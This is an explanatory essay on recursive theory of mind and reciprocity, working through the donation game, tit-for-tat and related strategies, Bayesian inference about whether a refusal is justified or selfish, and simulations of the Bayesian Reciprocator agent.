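# Recursive theory of mind in agents that learn about each other's beliefs

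## Reciprocity, theory of mind and the refusal that can be read in two ways

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. It becomes recursive when those others have the same ability, so that one has to consider what they believe about oneself and about third parties. Game theorists, cognitive scientists and AI researchers study recursive theory of mind largely because it matters for cooperation. People tend to help those they think are helpful, so anyone judging a person's conduct is often seeing the result of that person's judgement of someone else.

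Bob has a chance to do Alice a favour and doesn't take it. Later, Alice declines to do Bob a favour. Carol sees Alice decline and may soon have to decide whether to help her, but she can't tell from the refusal alone why Alice declined. Alice may care only about her own gain, in which case she would have turned down anyone and Carol should expect nothing from her. Or Alice may readily help others but have concluded that Bob does not. Her refusal would be selfish withholding in the first case and justified withholding in the second ("justified defection" in the literature on reputation).

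People seem to judge a refusal to help someone unhelpful as neither good nor bad. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, told 200 people in Japan about a restaurant worker whom a colleague asks to take over a night shift. When the colleague was hard-working and always willing to cover for others, participants thought badly of a worker who refused, with a median rating of 6 on a scale from 3 to 15. When the colleague was a known shirker, the median was 9, the middle of the scale. The median was also 9 in two more experiments, each with 200 new participants, one about a request for personal advice and the other about a giving game. The ratings clustered around the middle instead of forming the two peaks expected if some participants had approved and others disapproved. Yamamoto and colleagues leave open whether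 the participants did not know what to think or preferred not to judge.

### The donation game

To study the exchange more precisely, researchers reduce it to the donation game. One player, the donor, can either pay a cost to give the other player, the recipient, a larger benefit, or keep the money. The first illustration in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) sets the cost at 1 and the benefit at 3, so a gift leaves the pair 2 richer in total. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), the game is appealing because it isolates the question of how an onlooker should revise a donor's reputation after a single act.

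If Alice and Bob each act as donor to the other at the same moment, Alice's payoffs are these:

| | Bob gives | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives | 2 | −1 |
| Alice keeps | 3 | 0 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice earns 1 more by keeping than by giving, and the same holds for Bob. But if both keep, they end with nothing, when each could have had 2 if both had given. A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between private and joint interest. Giving is called cooperation and keeping is called defection.

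The dilemma remains even if the players take turns. David Hume gave an example in 1740, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), of two neighbouring farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each needs the other's help with the harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later reasons that once her neighbour's crop is in, he will have nothing more to gain from her and won't help. So neither helps the other, and much of the corn rots.

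### Reciprocity and its feuds

Hume's farmers might do better if they expected many more harvests together, or if the rest of the village were watching. Direct reciprocity, which means helping those who helped you, can sustain cooperation when the same two people keep meeting. Indirect reciprocity means helping those who have a record of helping others. It can work between people who will never meet again, if others learn how they behaved.

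Either kind fails if help goes to the wrong people. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) calculates what simple strategies earn against one another in a turn-taking donation game with a benefit of 3 and occasional mistakes. Two players who always give earn 190 each over the game, and two who always keep earn 10 each. (Those totals correspond to 100 moves per player, with a mistake in one move out of twenty.) When one player always keeps and the other always gives, the keeper earns 280 and the giver loses 80. A reciprocator therefore needs to recognise exploiters and stop giving to them, while still giving to other reciprocators.

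Tit-for-tat is the best-known attempt. A player who follows it gives on the first move and afterwards copies whatever the partner did last. This works tolerably well against a partner who always keeps, and the tit-for-tat player finishes slightly above zero. It works badly when two tit-for-tat players meet and one of them makes a mistake. Suppose Bob gives, Alice gives, and then Bob keeps by accident. Alice copies him and keeps, Bob copies her and keeps, and neither gives again until one of them makes another mistake. In the calculations of Zagorsky and colleagues, two tit-for-tat players earn only 104.5 each, a little over half of what two unconditional givers earn. For the version with simultaneous moves, *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (2020) puts the long-run average for such a pair as low as that of two players who choose at random.

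The first refusal in this feud was an accident and each later one was retaliation for the one before, so neither side is an exploiter. But a tit-for-tat player responds only to its partner's last move, so it reacts to a refusal in the same way whether the cause was accident, retaliation or greed.

One remedy is to forgive by a fixed rule. A player using the strategy that Zagorsky and colleagues call Forgiver responds to a refusal by keeping once, then gives again whatever the partner has done in the meantime. Two such players recover from a slip within three rounds and earn 174.8 each. Against a real exploiter, however, a Forgiver player gives on every second move and ends at −36.1. It would do better if it could tell which refusals to forgive.

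Indirect reciprocity has a version of the same problem. Suppose the village adds a point to a person's reputation for each gift and subtracts one for each refusal, which is close to what the literature calls image scoring. Alice then loses standing by refusing Bob, even if everybody agrees that he deserved it. Okada (2020), in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, calls this the scoring dilemma. People who withhold help from exploiters lose help themselves, so they have a reason to keep helping exploiters.

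Mistakes can be action errors or observation errors. Bob's slip was an action error, an act other than the one he intended. Everyone saw the same act, and only his intention was hidden. In an observation error, the act is as intended but somebody sees it as something else. Suppose Bob gives and Alice wrongly believes that he kept. She then refuses him in good faith, but Carol, who saw the gift, sees her refuse someone who was generous. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that observation errors are harder to deal with because people end up with different beliefs while each assumes that everyone saw the same thing.

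### Reading an aim from an act

Carol needs theory of mind to interpret Alice's refusal. Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026), in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, define a person's order of theory of mind as the number of times they can switch from one mental perspective to another. At order 0 Carol can think only about facts and behaviour, such as "Alice did not give to Bob." At order 1 she can think about how Alice sees the world, such as "Alice knows that Bob did not give to her." At order 2 she can form nested beliefs about how Alice sees another mind, such as "Alice believes that Bob cares only about himself." Carol needs only order 1 to accuse Alice of selfishness, because the accusation concerns what Alice wants, but she needs order 2 for the defence of Alice, at least as just stated.

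None of this tells Carol which thought is true. A common approach in cognitive science starts from the assumption that people pursue their aims sensibly. Planning runs from an aim to the actions that serve it. Inverse planning runs the other way, from the actions one has seen to the aims that would have made them sensible. Several aims may fit the same action, so the result is a set of probabilities, and Bayes' rule gives the way to revise them. Take the probability that each explanation had before the act, multiply it by the probability of the act if that explanation were true, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. In notation:

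P(type | act) ∝ P(act | type) × P(type)

The vertical bar means "given" and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

Some numbers make the point about Alice clearer. Let there be three types of people. A selfish person always means to keep, an altruist always means to give, and a reciprocator means to give except to those she takes to be selfish. One act in twenty is a slip. Before she has seen anything, Carol thinks it 50% likely that Alice is a reciprocator and 25% likely that she is each of the others, which is how Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues divide the starting beliefs of their own agents when these three types are in play. Suppose also that a single refusal is enough for a reciprocator to take Bob for selfish. Carol's beliefs then come out as follows, with rounding:

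| What Carol has seen | Selfish | Reciprocator | Altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Alice keeps, Bob having done nothing wrong | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| Alice keeps after Bob kept | 33% | 66% | 2% |
| Alice gives after Bob kept | 5% | 9% | 86% |

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe the same pattern for Bob's own beliefs about Alice. An unprovoked refusal makes her look selfish, a refusal after he has refused her has two possible explanations, and a gift after he has refused her marks her as an altruist.

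The only input that changes between the second row and the third is the probability that a reciprocator would keep, which rises from 5% to 95% because of what Alice now believes about Bob. Carol can't observe that belief or Alice's aims. If Alice never learned of Bob's refusal, 86% is still the right figure, even though Bob did refuse.

### Who knows what the others know

How safely Carol can assume that Alice knew depends on how the news spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a class of students who each arrive knowing that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, because every student knows it, but each may think she is the only one. Then one of them says aloud that the instructor will be late. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge, meaning that each student now knows that the others know, knows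 that they know that she knows, and so on without end.

If Bob refuses Alice in the village square while Carol is standing next to her, his refusal is common knowledge between the two women. Carol can then use the third row of the table with some confidence, and Alice can count on her doing so. If each woman instead hears of Bob's refusal separately and in private, both know the same fact about him, but if Alice then refuses Bob, Carol can no longer be sure that Alice knew about his refusal. Alice might reasonably give to Bob after all, because she fears how Carol would interpret a refusal.

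### Three views of what Carol needs

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that players need a recursive theory of mind to tell justified from selfish withholding, because the difference lies in what the player who withheld believed. They built an agent on this principle, the Bayesian Reciprocator, which values another player's payoff in proportion to its belief that the other player is the same kind of agent.

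Much of the research on reputation assumes simpler reasoning. If Bob's refusal is on a record that everyone can consult, Carol needs only an assessment rule, which labels a donor good or bad based on the donor's act and the recipient's label. The rule must let a good person who refuses a bad one stay good. Theorists searched 4,096 candidate norms and found eight that can stabilise cooperation, all of which have this feature, as Yamamoto and colleagues note in their study of the night shift. On this view, Carol can clear Alice using only public records of conduct, without considering what Alice believes, so her reasoning stays at order 0.

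A third group of researchers doubts that designers have to build in special machinery for modelling other players. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train neural networks on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half of its games against another learner and half against simple players with randomly drawn strategies, without being told which kind of partner it had. The networks came to cooperate, although the researchers had supplied no assumptions about how the partners learn. To do well, a network still had to infer from the moves what kind of partner it faced, but ordinary training against varied partners was enough to produce that ability without anyone programming in beliefs about beliefs.

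## The argument that a learner's beliefs must be modelled

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues base their case for recursion on two formulas. One defines the Bayesian Reciprocator's preferences, and the other defines how it learns about the players it meets.

### What the Bayesian Reciprocator wants

In each game the agent takes the action with the highest utility, where utility is

U_i = R_i + Σ_j R_j × B_ij(U = U_i)

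The agent is i, and j is each of the other players in turn. R_i and R_j are the payoffs they would get from the action. B_ij(U = U_i) is the probability i assigns to j having the same utility function as i.

In a donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, giving is worth −1 + 3B to the agent and keeping is worth 0, so the agent gives if B is above 1/3. If the cost were 2, it would give only if B were above 2/3. The more confident the agent is in a partner, the higher the cost it will accept to help.

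The definition looks circular, because a Bayesian Reciprocator is a player who cares about Bayesian Reciprocators. In practice, the agent has a list of types that another player might be, including its own type, and assigns a probability to each. In the basic version, the other types are the selfish player, who counts only R_i, and the altruist, who counts everybody's payoff in full.

The agent rewards players for being like itself, which is not quite the same as rewarding generosity. Once it is certain that a partner is an altruist, B is 0 and the altruist gets no more help than a selfish player would. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues accept this and call their agent a parochial cooperator. But the formula treats refusing a known altruist as just as justified as refusing an exploiter, which is hard to defend.

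The formula also covers only the payoffs of the current game, so the agent never gives in order to look good or to keep a partner's goodwill for later games, though people often do. Kleiman-Weiner's *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"*, a thesis outline, describes a model of how people share out rewards in which their utility includes the judgements they expect others to make of them. The Bayesian Reciprocator has no such term and needs other players' beliefs only to interpret their actions.

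### Where the recursion comes in

After seeing j act, the agent revises its belief about j:

B_ij(U | a_j) ∝ P(a_j | U, G, B_ji) × B_ij(U)

This rule extends the one Carol applied to Alice by adding G, the game in which j acted, and B_ji, what j believes about i. The game matters because a refusal is weaker evidence of selfishness when the gift would have been expensive. To find the probability of the act a_j, the agent works out what a player with utility function U and beliefs B_ji would choose in G. It gives that action a high probability and the other actions a small one, in case j made a mistake.

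B_ji matters for only one of the three types, the reciprocator, who in this donation game intends to give or keep depending on which side of 1/3 her belief falls. Without reciprocators, the agent could drop B_ji from the formula. With them, it must estimate j's private beliefs to finish the calculation. Player j formed those beliefs using the same formula with the roles reversed, so they depend in turn on an estimate of what i believes.

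Earlier Bayesian models of theory of mind had no such loop. As Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out, those models put an observer outside the scene, who watched one or more agents and inferred what they believed and wanted, or whether one of them was helping or hindering another. The agents formed no beliefs about the observer, so predicting them required knowing how they saw the world but not how they saw the observer.

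The earlier models stayed simple because their agents were not learning about one another's characters, not just because the observer was outside the interaction. Carol is also an outside observer, but she still has to estimate Alice's belief about Bob.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that, because of the loop, players without a recursive theory of mind "will not be able to distinguish" justified withholding from selfish withholding.

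### A slip between two reciprocators

This example shows what the extra term does. Alice and Bob are both reciprocators, but neither knows this about the other. Each starts with the same beliefs about the other that Carol had about Alice: probability 0.5 for reciprocator, 0.25 for selfish and 0.25 for altruist. A gift lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. Each agent carries out its intended act with probability 0.9, a value chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

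Bob moves first. His belief of 0.5 is above 1/3, so he means to give, but he keeps by accident. Alice sees only that he kept. A reciprocator or an altruist in Bob's position would have meant to give, so either would keep only by accident.

| What Bob might be | Alice's belief before | Chance that he keeps | Product | Alice's belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.17 |
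| Selfish | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| Altruist | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.3, and dividing each by 0.3 gives the last column. Giving to Bob is now worth −1 + 3 × 0.17 to Alice, or about −0.5. She keeps because she actually expects to lose by giving.

Bob has to interpret Alice's refusal. If he models her belief, he realises that it has dropped to 0.17 and that a reciprocator with that belief would intend to keep. If he assumes her belief stayed at 0.5, he thinks a reciprocator would have intended to give.

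| What Alice might be | Bob's belief before | Chance that she keeps if her belief is 0.17 | Bob's belief after | Chance that she keeps if her belief is 0.5 | Bob's belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Selfish | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Altruist | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The figure of 0.64 is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.225 + 0.025), and the figure of 0.17 is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.225 + 0.025).

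Bob's belief that Alice is a reciprocator is 0.64, so he gives. Alice then multiplies her current belief in each type by the chance that it would give. Using unrounded beliefs, the results are 0.17 × 0.9 = 0.15 for a reciprocator, 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 for a selfish player and 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.075 for an altruist. The total is 0.3, so her belief that Bob is a reciprocator returns to 0.5. For each type, one of Bob's two moves was likely and the other unlikely, so the evidence cancels. Alice gives on her next move. This raises Bob's belief that she is a reciprocator to 0.9, because a selfish player would probably have kept again and an altruist would probably not have refused him earlier.

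Bob's belief is 0.17, so he keeps. Alice expects that a reciprocator in his position would have understood her and given, so she lowers her belief in him to 0.02. The feud deepens, although neither of them is selfish and only one act was a mistake.

Alice would have refused whether she was a reciprocator or selfish, so Bob can't tell from her refusal which she is. Before the refusal he thought it twice as likely that she was a reciprocator as that she was selfish, and afterwards he still does (0.64 against 0.32). Modelling her belief lets him recognise this, so he avoids a false conclusion and gives her the chance to do something more informative.

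Alice also has to be right about what Bob believes. Suppose she thinks he misread her refusal and decided she was not worth giving to. A reciprocator in his position would then have intended to keep, so his gift looks like the act of an altruist. Her belief that he is a reciprocator falls to 0.10, and she goes on keeping while he gives. She can avoid this only by accounting for what Bob believes about her beliefs about him. In the illustration, both can calculate these beliefs because they know each other's starting point and have seen the same moves. The agent of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relies on a similar shortcut.

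### Kindness that depends on beliefs

About thirty years earlier, economists had tied the meaning of an act to beliefs. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, proposed a theory of people who repay both kindness and spite in kind, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

In one example, the man and woman in a couple must each choose between the opera and a boxing match without consulting each other. If they go to different events, both get nothing. If they both go to the opera, he gets 2X and she gets X, where X is a positive number that sets the stakes. If they both go to the boxing match, he gets X and she gets 2X.

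Suppose he expects her to choose boxing. If he thinks she expects to meet him there, her choice serves them both, and he has no reason to thank or resent her. He goes to the boxing and gets X. If he thinks she expects him at the opera, then she is passing up a meeting to spoil his evening, even though this leaves her worse off too. Her choice is the same in both cases, and only his belief about her belief differs.

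Rabin puts this into a utility function:

U_i = π_i + f_j × (1 + f_i)

Here π_i is i's material payoff, f_i is how kind i is being to j, and f_j is how kind i believes j is being to i. Negative kindness values mean unkindness. In the hostile case, f_j is −1. Giving in and going to the boxing would then be worth X − 1 to him, and going to the opera alone is worth 0. If X is below 1, he would rather go to the opera alone.

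The example also shows why payoffs can't depend only on what the two of them do. When she chooses boxing, he strictly prefers boxing in one equilibrium and the opera in the other. No such payoffs can represent both preferences, so beliefs have to enter the utility function. Rabin adds in a footnote that Van Kolpin found a way to use conventional game theory by making the choice of beliefs part of each player's strategy, though this still requires modelling beliefs.

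Economists call his belief about what she expects a second-order belief. It requires only order 1 on the count of perspectives introduced earlier, because he attributes to her an expectation about his behaviour, not a belief about his mind.

Rabin also applies the theory to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 4X if both cooperate and X if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6X and the other gets 0. Mutual defection is always an equilibrium, and mutual cooperation is one too if X is below 1/4. Plain altruism can't produce both equilibria. Someone who would give up 2X so that a cooperating partner gets 4X more would surely give up X so that a defecting partner gets 5X more, and so would cooperate with defectors as well. If the partner has no choice but to cooperate, the theory predicts that the player will defect, because forced cooperation isn't a kindness that the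 player would want to return.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, give an example closer to the donation game. He can stay put, which leaves her with 5, or reach out. If he reaches out, she can take, which gives her 9 and him 1, or give, which does the reverse. Whether reaching out is kind depends on p, the probability that he assigned to her taking. The measure of kindness is what he expected her to get, minus the midpoint between the most and the least he thought he could have left her with:

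9p + (1 − p) − ½ × [5 + 9p + (1 − p)] = 4p − 2

If he thought she would probably take, he was being generous. If he thought she would probably give, he was trying to get the 9 himself. If she cares enough about reciprocity, she wants to give in the first case and take in the second. But she can't see p, so she has to form a belief about it. Bob has the same problem when he needs to know that Alice's belief has fallen to 0.17.

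Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, extended the theory to games in which people move in turn and revise their view of each other's kindness along the way. For two players, i's utility is

U_i = π_i + Y_i × κ_ij × λ_ij

where Y_i is how much i cares about reciprocity, κ_ij is i's kindness to j, and λ_ij is how kind i believes j is being to i. (The notation here is slightly simpler than the original.) The product is positive when the two kinds of kindness have the same sign, so a player gains by matching kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma with turns, the second mover always answers defection with defection. She answers cooperation with cooperation if Y is above 1 and with defection if Y is below 0.5. In between, she cooperates with probability (2Y − 1)/Y.

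This theory does not allow for Bob's slip, because its players treat every act as deliberate. Even a second mover who was certain of cooperation will conclude, on seeing a defection, that the first mover meant it. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger make this assumption because the second mover might otherwise still think the first mover kind and have no motive to retaliate. Their players also start with correct beliefs about one another's strategies, as an equilibrium requires, whereas Alice and Bob start unsure and have to learn. In *Belief-updating rule and sequential reciprocity*, Jiang and Wu (2019) dispute the theory's rule for revising beliefs. They argue that people do not always judge kindness by their latest beliefs, and show that a different rule changes the predictions.

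The closest forerunner of the Bayesian Reciprocator's utility function is in Levine (1998), *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*. It leaves intentions aside and asks what sort of person the other player is:

U_i = R_i + Σ_j R_j × (a_i + λa_j) / (1 + λ)

Each player has a private level of altruism, a, between −1 and 1, where negative values mean spite. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much player i's regard for player j depends on j's own altruism. Because a_j is private, i has to infer it from what j does.

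Levine tested the idea on the ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands a share of a sum of money and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In the last round of experiments with $10 at stake, most proposers demanded no more than $6, and responders rejected many demands that would have left them with something. If λ is 0, the rejections imply a certain amount of spite in the population, and proposers from that same population should have demanded a good deal more than they did. The model fits the data much better if λ is positive. A large demand then suggests that the proposer is spiteful, and even a fairly altruistic responder may be mean to someone she believes is spiteful, which amounts to justified withholding.

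A known altruist does well under Levine's formula but badly under that of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues. The two approaches also differ in how they handle nested beliefs. Levine's game is an ordinary game with private information that standard methods can solve. A proposer still has to consider what the responder will infer from a demand, but the equilibrium determines everyone's strategies and beliefs together, so no player has to build them up level by level.

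### In what sense nested beliefs are needed

The argument from the two formulas supports, to different degrees, three possible claims about an agent without nested beliefs: that it cannot tell justified from selfish withholding, that it can but makes worse inferences, or that it makes worse inferences but earns no less.

The claim of impossibility holds at most for players whose acts depend on hidden, changing beliefs about others. If beliefs were visible, Bob could read Alice's 0.17 and would have nothing to infer. If Alice's belief about him never changed, he could treat her as one more fixed type. A tit-for-tat player's acts depend on its partner's last move, which the partner already knows. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) reports that an agent cooperates much more with a tit-for-tat partner when it plans further ahead, because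 cooperating now leads the partner to cooperate later. The paper mentions recursive theory of mind only as an extension for future work.

Even with players of the right kind, Bob could in principle do without a model of Alice's beliefs. Her belief fell to 0.17 because of a starting point he knew and a move he saw, so he could instead use a table that lists what a reciprocator would do next after every possible history of moves. He would arrive at the same 0.64 without representing a belief. But the table would be very large, since twenty moves with two options each allow more than a million histories, and its entries would be useless once the payoffs changed. Alice's belief summarises the whole history in a few numbers that work in any game. If Alice and Bob have seen different things, the table must also be based on what Alice saw, so Bob has to consider her point of view anyway. Logically,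 he only needs to work out how she would respond to what she has seen, and modelling her beliefs is a compact way to do that.

The argument is stronger if "need" means that inferences are worse without a model of the learner's beliefs. A reciprocator in Alice's position would refuse with probability 0.9, but Bob ignored her belief and put the probability at 0.1, a ninefold error that applying Bayes' rule doesn't correct.

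However, Bob needs only a rough estimate of whether Alice has lost faith in him. Suppose he puts the probability that she has at q. The chance that a reciprocator would refuse him is then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q). By the same table, he ends up above 1/3, and so gives, if that chance is above 0.25, which requires q to be above about 0.19. A crude rule such as "excuse a refusal that follows one of mine" would have worked just as well here.

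The crude rule fails when the history is different. Suppose Alice and Bob have cooperated for a long time, and she believes with probability 0.9 that he is a reciprocator, with 0.05 on each of the other types. One slip by Bob lowers the 0.9 only to 0.64, so if she is a reciprocator herself, she would still intend to give. If she refuses him now, she has either slipped or been selfish all along, and Bob would be wrong to excuse her refusal as retaliation for his. The last two moves are the same as before, and only the difference in her belief changes what they mean. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe the same effect in their agent, which forgives errors less readily early in a relationship than later.

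Inferring intentions without the reasons behind them can make matters worse. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) describes agents that try to distinguish hostile intent from accident. If a slip persuades one agent that its partner is hostile, it retaliates. The partner correctly infers that the retaliation was intentional and retaliates in turn, and the conflict escalates as each continues to read the other's intentions accurately. When the same kind of agent plays against tit-for-tat, slips disrupt play only briefly, because tit-for-tat has no beliefs for a slip to change. Alice's refusal of Bob was also intentional, and Bob will draw the wrong lesson if he infers that she meant it without considering why.

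Modelling nested beliefs allows better inferences, but these may not be worth the extra computation in practice. According to a contribution to *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the computation required grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. The paper's alternative treats the beliefs of all the agents together as one point in a geometric space. This represents what each agent believes, but not what each believes about the others' beliefs.

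Evidence also suggests that agents can cooperate without much sophistication. In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) found that cooperation favours lower levels of theory of mind in an evolutionary model. Neuroscience News' *Rethinking the Prisoner's Dilemma* reports simulations in which agents that merely adjusted their behaviour to each partner outcompeted selfish ones. Neither result contradicts the illustration, because an agent may misread some refusals and still do well enough, particularly if its partners are simple or mistakes are rare.

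Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues base their practical case on simulated evolution, in which their agent does well against fixed strategies and against players who are selfish, altruistic or averse to inequality. These results are evidence for the combination of conditional generosity, Bayesian learning and nested beliefs. To show what the nesting alone contributes, they could test the agent against a second Bayesian Reciprocator that is identical except that it assumes its partner's opinion of it never changes, as Bob does in the unhappy version of the story.

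## How the Bayesian Reciprocator fares in simulated evolution

In simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, the Bayesian Reciprocator competes with other types of player for a place in a population. In one set, no player faces the same decision twice. In the other, the players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and the Bayesian Reciprocator meets strategies that theorists developed for that game over several decades.

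### A new game every time

A program called the Game Generator supplies the decisions in the first set. Each time, it makes one player the donor and one or two others possible recipients. It then creates options with random costs and benefits, such as "pay 1 to give Bob 3" or "pay 2 to give Carol 7". The donor can also do nothing. A gift is always worth more to the recipient than it costs the donor. In the main experiments, the average cost is 1, and the recipient gets on average 5 more than the donor pays. At those averages, the agent will give to anyone it thinks is more than about 17% likely to be of its own type, so these conditions favour cooperation.

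The options have no labels and come in random order. A tit-for-tat player can't take part because it has nothing to copy when its partner's last options are no longer available. The Bayesian Reciprocator competes with players that also choose by comparing payoffs, mainly the selfish player and the altruist.

Types spread by the Moran process. In a population of ten, one player at a time reconsiders its type. It usually copies another player, and is more likely to copy a type that has earned more, but with probability 0.001 it adopts a type at random instead. Selection is strong because, by the published formula, one extra point of expected earnings makes a type's odds of being copied about seven times higher. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that their results don't depend on these settings.

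Chance and mutation keep bringing in new types, so no type takes over permanently. The results therefore give each type's long-run share of the population. Below, a type "prevails" if it has the largest share.

### Repeated play in private

To study direct reciprocity, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated pairs of players who interacted repeatedly without observers and acted by mistake one time in forty. Bayesian Reciprocators prevailed when each pair played at least three rounds, while selfish players did so in shorter games.

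The agent needs those extra rounds to make up for what it loses to selfish partners, because it begins by giving, even to a stranger. It often recognises a selfish partner within a few rounds and stops giving, which limits the loss. Its gains from a partner of its own type keep growing as long as they keep playing.

Slips make recognition slower, so the agent needs more rounds when they are common. With nine rounds, it prevails at error rates up to just under 0.3. The population as a whole also earns more where the agent prevails, so it wins by cooperating rather than by exploiting others more cleverly. In a further test, it beats an inequality-averse player, which tries to keep its running total equal to its partner's.

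The agent takes much longer to tell an altruist from another reciprocator. Both give to a partner they trust, so a gift is equally likely from either and doesn't change their relative probabilities. In the donation game of the earlier example, a long run of gifts rules out the selfish type and raises the agent's belief in a reciprocator from 0.5 to about 0.67 and in an altruist from 0.25 to about 0.33. The agent learns more from a gift that lowers the giver's payoff by almost as much as it raises the recipient's, because an altruist will always make such a gift but a reciprocator will do so only if nearly certain of its partner. An accidental refusal by the agent is also informative, because an altruist keeps giving regardless.

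Altruists benefit from being mistaken for reciprocators, since a Bayesian Reciprocator stops helping a partner once it is sure that the partner is an altruist. The mistake may harm reciprocators, because altruists who pass for them earn about as much as they do. The number of altruists can then grow by chance, which lets selfish players invade by exploiting the altruists. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention that one type can help another invade in this way, which can make a population cycle between types.

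### One meeting, many witnesses

In the simulations of indirect reciprocity, each pair meets only once, but the whole population may see what happens. The Bayesian Reciprocator needs no adjustment, because its update rule works equally well on games it has only watched. Selfish players prevail when few acts are visible, but as more become visible, Bayesian Reciprocators take over and average payoffs rise sharply.

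Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also tracked beliefs in a population of four Bayesian Reciprocators, three selfish players and three altruists, with every act visible. The agents now identify altruists quickly because they can watch them give to players already known to be selfish. If one act in ten is a slip, as in the earlier example, such a gift is nine times as likely from an altruist as from a reciprocator. One such gift turns odds of two to one in favour of a reciprocator into nine to two in favour of an altruist.

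In this setting, cooperation survives action error rates above 0.20, although a larger share of acts must then be visible. Observation errors are far more damaging because they leave players with conflicting beliefs. Selfish players prevail once the observation error rate reaches 0.075, even when every act is visible.

Most people deal with some partners repeatedly and hear about others, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also varied repetition and visibility together. They found a roughly linear relationship between the two, which suggests that more of one can make up for less of the other.

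### Against strategies built for the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma has two fixed moves, so the classic strategies can compete. Each of the rivals below responds only to the previous round. The table shows how likely each is to cooperate after every possible outcome of that round.

| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only it cooperated | Only its partner cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
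| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Extortion | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 |

All the strategies cooperate in the first round except the unconditional defector and the extortioner. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move if the partner cooperated and changes it if the partner defected. The extortioner cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for its partner, while keeping its own gains at about twice the partner's.

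These simulations used populations of 100 agents. Mutations were so rare that each mutant's type either took over or died out before the next mutant appeared, so nearly all agents were of the same type at any given time.

Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, the most successful cooperative strategy is win-stay-lose-shift when players move simultaneously and Forgiver when they take turns. But unconditional defectors prevail unless errors are rare, games are long and the benefit of cooperation is large relative to its cost. According to Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, the cooperative strategies break down completely once the error rate exceeds 0.1.

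The Bayesian Reciprocator becomes the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested when it is added to the simulation. It still beats every rival at two to three times the error rate at which the others fail, and it sustains cooperation when the benefit is closer to the cost. The same version succeeds whether players move simultaneously or in turn. Defectors dominate only in the harshest conditions, such as very short games with a low benefit. The results are the same when the simulation includes every deterministic strategy that responds to the previous round.

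### Why graded beliefs lead to forgiveness

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues attribute the agent's tolerance of errors mainly to its graded beliefs. Generous tit-for-tat forgives about two-thirds of defections, whoever the partner is, whereas the Bayesian Reciprocator takes into account how common errors are and how the partner has behaved before.

The next table shows how the agent responds to one refusal from a partner who had no reason to refuse. With the payoffs from the earlier example, the agent gives if its belief that the partner is a reciprocator is above 1/3. That belief again starts at 0.5 for a new partner and 0.9 for a trusted one.

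| Chance of a slip | Belief in a new partner after one refusal | Belief in a trusted partner after one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.84 |

If slips are common, a refusal is weak evidence of selfishness, and the agent keeps giving even to a stranger. If one act in ten is a slip, it forgives the trusted partner but not the stranger. If slips are very rare, even the trusted partner falls just short of 1/3, and the agent would forgive only a partner with a better record.

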